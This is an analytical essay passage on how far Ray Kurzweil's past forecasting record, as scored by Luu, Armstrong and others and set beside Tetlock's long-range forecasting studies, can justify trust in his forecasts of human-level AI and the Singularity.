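Inside knowledge alone isn't enough to forecast well. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had as much information about the industry as Gates had a decade earlier, yet he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share. Luu chose the specialists from memory, partly because he already knew they had done well, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Caplan won mainly by betting against other people's unlikely claims, so his perfect score resembles Brooks's success with "no earlier than" forecasts.

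The specialists also forecast over shorter periods. Yegge's 2004 predictions were mostly about the next five to ten years in a field where he worked every day. Luu answers that futurists do badly over short periods too, which is a reasonable defence of the ranking. But none of the specialists he scored had made a set of predictions thirty or forty years ahead, which is how far ahead Kurzweil's 2005 book placed the Singularity.

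## What a track record can show about an event that has never happened

Kurzweil's checked predictions mostly looked ten or twenty years ahead, while his 2005 book placed the Singularity forty years ahead. His admirers and critics both use the record to judge that forecast anyway. The admirers cite his own score of 86% and the critics can cite Luu's 7%, but they reason in the same way:

1. Someone scored the earlier predictions fairly.
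2. The new forecast is of the same kind as the earlier ones.
3. The forecaster still uses the same method.
4. So the new forecast is about as likely to come true as the earlier ones were.

Judging a forecast by the forecaster's track record works well for a weather service, whose forecast for tomorrow closely resembles thousands that people have already checked. It works much less well for the Singularity, because no such event has ever happened.

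### From past predictions to the next one

Assessors score Kurzweil's past forecasts so differently that people who accept the argument from his track record can reach almost any conclusion by choosing the assessor. Even if everyone agreed on one score, it would apply only to forecasts like the ones that were scored.

Kurzweil did better on software than on materials, virtual reality or life expectancy. Human-level AI is mainly a software forecast, so his overall score may understate his skill there. His forecasts of nanorobots and unlimited lifespans are in the fields where he did worst, so the overall score overstates his skill in those areas.

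Kurzweil's 1999 predictions also scored lower over the longer time span. Armstrong's volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42% of judgements for 2009 and 24% for 2019. If the share keeps falling by 18 points a decade, it will be 6% for 2029 and below zero for 2039, which is impossible. If it falls by the same proportion each decade, it will be about 14% for 2029 and 8% for 2039. Two scores aren't enough to show which pattern is right, or whether there is one, and the predictions for 2029 can't be judged yet.

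Many of Kurzweil's correct forecasts were about technologies that already existed in 1999, such as portable computers, and later became cheaper or more common. But nobody has built an early version of the Singularity that could spread in the same way.

The third premise is the safest. Luu complains that Kurzweil kept forecasting by the same method after most of his earlier forecasts had failed. A forecaster who had changed methods could ask us to discount the old record, as Yudkowsky does with his writing from 2001 and earlier. Kurzweil can't easily do that, because he still presents his record as a reason to trust him.

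### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster announces 80% of the events that happen and 60% of those that don't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 such events, 100 happen and the forecaster announces 80 of them. The other 900 don't happen, but the forecaster announces 540 of those too. An announcement therefore raises the chance of the event only to

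80 ÷ (80 + 540) ≈ 13%.

If the forecaster announces only 20% of the events that don't happen, there are 180 false alarms instead of 540, and the chance that an announced event happens rises to 80 ÷ 260, or about 31%.

We can't tell from a past hit rate which of these forecasters we are listening to, because the rate also depends on how often events happen in the field the forecaster chose.

| | Forecaster in an easy field | Forecaster in a hard field |
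|---|---|---|
| Share of possible events in the field that happen | 90% | 20% |
| Announces, of events that happen | 80% | 80% |
| Announces, of events that don't | 60% | 20% |
| Past hit rate | 92% | 50% |
| Chance of a new 10% event after an announcement | 13% | 31% |

The forecaster with the much better hit rate gives us much less information about the new event.

We can't calculate Kurzweil's false-alarm rate from his record. His wrong predictions are false alarms, but the rate also depends on how many developments seemed possible in 1999 and didn't happen, including those he considered and rejected. We can't count these from his books, which mostly contain the developments he expected.

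The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring how well experts forecast politics, avoided this problem by giving forecasters a list of events to judge. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists and well-educated generalists had estimated how likely it was that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions.

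We can calculate both rates from the study's published counts if we treat any forecast above 50% as an announcement and leave out forecasts of exactly 50%.

| Forecasters and topic | Announced, of events that happened | Announced, of events that didn't | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 74% | 1.9% | 77% |
| Others on proliferation | 41% | 2.2% | 55% |
| Border specialists | 37% | 1.8% | 76% |
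| Others on borders | 34% | 2.0% | 73% |

The two groups of specialists had almost the same hit rate, but the proliferation specialists predicted twice as large a share of the events in their field. It was therefore much more reassuring when they didn't expect a country to get the bomb than when the border specialists didn't expect a border to change.

Kurzweil also rarely attaches a probability to a prediction, so we can't test his calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that if half of someone's predictions come true, we should judge them very differently depending on whether they were 50% or 90% confident. Kurzweil has said that machines will inevitably exceed human intelligence, which suggests a probability close to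 100%, but we can't tell whether he was as confident in his 1999 prediction about computers in earrings.

### Ten years early or half as fast

People who think Kurzweil is broadly right have suggested two ways to correct his dates. One is that he is ten years early about everything. The other is that everything takes twice as long as he expects, so that a forecast made in year M for year D comes true in year

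M + 2 × (D − M).

| Forecast | Counted from | His date | Ten years late | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| The Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

The two corrections, adding ten years to Kurzweil's dates or doubling the time he allowed, give dates up to thirty years apart. His 1999 predictions for 2009 can't show which correction is better, because both move those predictions to 2019. His 1999 predictions for 2019 will be more useful, because they should come true by 2029 under the first correction and by 2039 under the second. One reader of the 2020 scores gave the first a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%, which leaves 60% for neither.

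Checking the list again in 2029 won't settle on its own whether the ten-year correction is right, though. Many of the predictions say that some product exists or is common, and once that becomes true it usually stays true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise over time even if no single delay fits them all. Support for the correction would require evidence that most of the predictions came true around 2029, not gradually over several decades.

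The half-speed correction also gives different results depending on the starting year. Kurzweil repeated his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 in his 2024 book. Doubling the wait gives 2059 if we count from 1999, but 2034 if we count from 2024. Someone who uses this correction needs a reason to prefer one starting year. The obvious reason to prefer 2024 is that he knew more by then, but that is also a reason to doubt that his old errors still apply.

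Neither correction fits fields that have advanced at different speeds.

| Forecast | His date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | 1997 | None |
| A supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second | 2009 | About 2012 | About three years |
| Remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year every year | By 2011 | Not yet | At least 15 years |

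A ten-year correction would have made the chess forecast worse. Both corrections move the life-expectancy forecast to 2021, when US life expectancy had fallen because of the pandemic. Luu points out that between 2001 and 2016 Kurzweil pushed this date back by more than one year for each year that passed. Adding a fixed number of years can't correct a date that moves back about as fast as time passes.

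We could correct each field's forecasts separately, but then we would be estimating how fast each technology is moving, and Kurzweil's dates would add little. Forecasts that combine several fields would also depend on the slowest one. Suppose human-level AI arrives five years late, and a safe way to connect billions of neurons to a computer arrives forty years late. People would merge with machines about forty years late, however accurate the AI forecast was. If the AI sped up work on the connection, as Kurzweil hopes, we would have another reason to doubt that delays measured before it existed still applied.

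### Evidence from beyond ten years

Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of the studies he found of other people's long-range forecasts, or from a new one he commissioned. He had looked for studies that checked large collections of forecasts at least ten years old.

Some of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964 someone predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Other predictions were precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the researchers had to estimate the answer from figures for other years. Most of the exercises also lacked probabilities and a baseline for comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results, so the forecasters had little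 reason to be careful.

He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these faults. But when Tetlock published his main book on expert judgement in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

The long-range study has since filled part of this gap. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The last column is for a simple rule that gives every case the average rate of change for the period.

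| Topic and time span | Specialists | Others | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters did worse over longer periods, but even at 25 years they beat the simple rule, which had the advantage of using actual rates of change that nobody could have known in advance. This is good evidence against the claim that all forecasting becomes useless after five or ten years.

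The study is much weaker evidence about technology. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known causes to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only 47 people took part, 15 of them specialists in proliferation, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the proliferation events came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' advantage rests largely on identifying those three. Forecasters in 1997 could also learn from countries that had already built a bomb, but there are no earlier singularities to learn from.

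In 1997 Tetlock asked the same forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody had done so since 1945, which makes the question closer to the Singularity in this respect.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. But if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. Their better record also doesn't help much with the rest of the century, because the two groups nearly agreed about it.

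Even the 25 peaceful years are hard to interpret. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A single run of history can't show whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The absence of a singularity so far is even weaker evidence about 2045, since Kurzweil never expected one by now.

Better evidence about the short term may not settle disputes about the long term. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought specialists and superforecasters together to discuss threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run risk from AI. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The superforecasters could appeal to their forecasting record and the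 specialists to their knowledge of the subject, but no one has a record of forecasting human extinction.

### Judging the person, the method or the steps

A track record could be evidence about the forecaster, about the method, or about the separate steps that a forecast needs.

Judging the person gives the same answer for everything Kurzweil predicts, so it gives no reason to trust his forecast of cheaper computing more than his forecast of nanorobots. It is still the quickest method, and sometimes the only one an outsider can use. Armstrong and colleagues recommend paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. They considered the 42% score impressive and thought it supported the idea that computing would keep improving exponentially, but they took his inflated self-assessment as a sign that he doesn't learn well from feedback.

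Luu prefers to judge forecasters by their method, partly because few of those now forecasting 10 to 50 years ahead have done so long enough to have a record. He found that the futurists' habit of applying a few big ideas to everything generally served them badly, "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". For example, someone who is right that computing matters enormously can still be wrong about roads, medicine and clothes.

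Luu had written nearly all of his analysis before he compared it with Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, and he found that they largely agreed. Tetlock's best forecasters also studied the details of each question and the limits of their data. This agreement is useful because Luu's good forecasters worked in the fields they were predicting, while Tetlock's mostly didn't.

However, detailed knowledge doesn't always help, as the border specialists showed. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear engineering provides firmer principles than the study of secession. If so, expertise should help more with forecasting computer hardware than with forecasting how society will respond to AI.

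Extrapolation is also too broad a method to have a single track record. Kurzweil extended a trend in computing prices with fair success and a trend in lifespans with very little. Armstrong and colleagues propose separating such cases before the results are in by asking whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. If one company had never designed its chips, for example, others would probably have kept computing prices on much the same curve.

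Kurzweil's wider law, which covers biological evolution and all technology, does badly on this test. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. The test relies on guesses about imaginary histories, but it shows that evidence for the computing trend doesn't automatically support the wider law.

Judging each causal step in a forecast takes more work than judging only the outcome. In 1997, one proliferation forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster made exceptions for South Asia and North Korea, where sanctions wouldn't overcome nationalist feeling, and said that India and Pakistan were close to declaring their weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following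 year, and North Korea did so in 2006. This forecast is more informative than a bare "yes" for three countries because someone in 1997 could have checked each reason separately.

We can do the same with Kurzweil's forecasts. Cheaper computing has a long record of its own, and AI software now has several years of test results, but nanorobots have neither. This seems to me the best of the three approaches because it uses evidence about what has to happen. Its weakness is that some steps, such as machines redesigning themselves without human help, have no history. For those we have only arguments, and Kurzweil's record can at most make us a little more or less inclined to trust his.

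### A sound direction with poor details

The best reply from Kurzweil's defenders is that these tests focus on details, while his forecasts are useful for the general direction they predict. A reader in 1999 could have ignored his claims about carbon nanotubes and still prepared well for small, connected computers.

*Futurism's Track Record* supports this reply. It reports that well-informed elites have almost always greatly underestimated what technology would make feasible, and that futurists who respected known physics were much more accurate in judging what was feasible. Futurists were often too optimistic about timing, however, and showed little ability to predict details or long-term social effects. These are one reader's impressions from many old predictions and histories, not a systematic survey, so they may reflect which futurists people still remember.

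I think the reply is right that errors of detail needn't discredit a general view. If a traveller says that a town lies to the north and gets every street name wrong, we should still go north. But a general forecast is easier to get right than a date, and it needs to be specific enough to fail. "Technology will transform human life" would fit almost any future, whereas "Machines will match people at most intellectual work this century" could turn out to be false, and many people in 1999 would have bet against it.

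The reply also helps some of Kurzweil's forecasts more than others. AI has moved a long way in the direction he described, so a defender can give up the 2029 date and keep most of the claim. The direction of his lifespan forecast is itself in doubt, because he predicted that gains in lifespan would accelerate, and in rich countries they have slowed.
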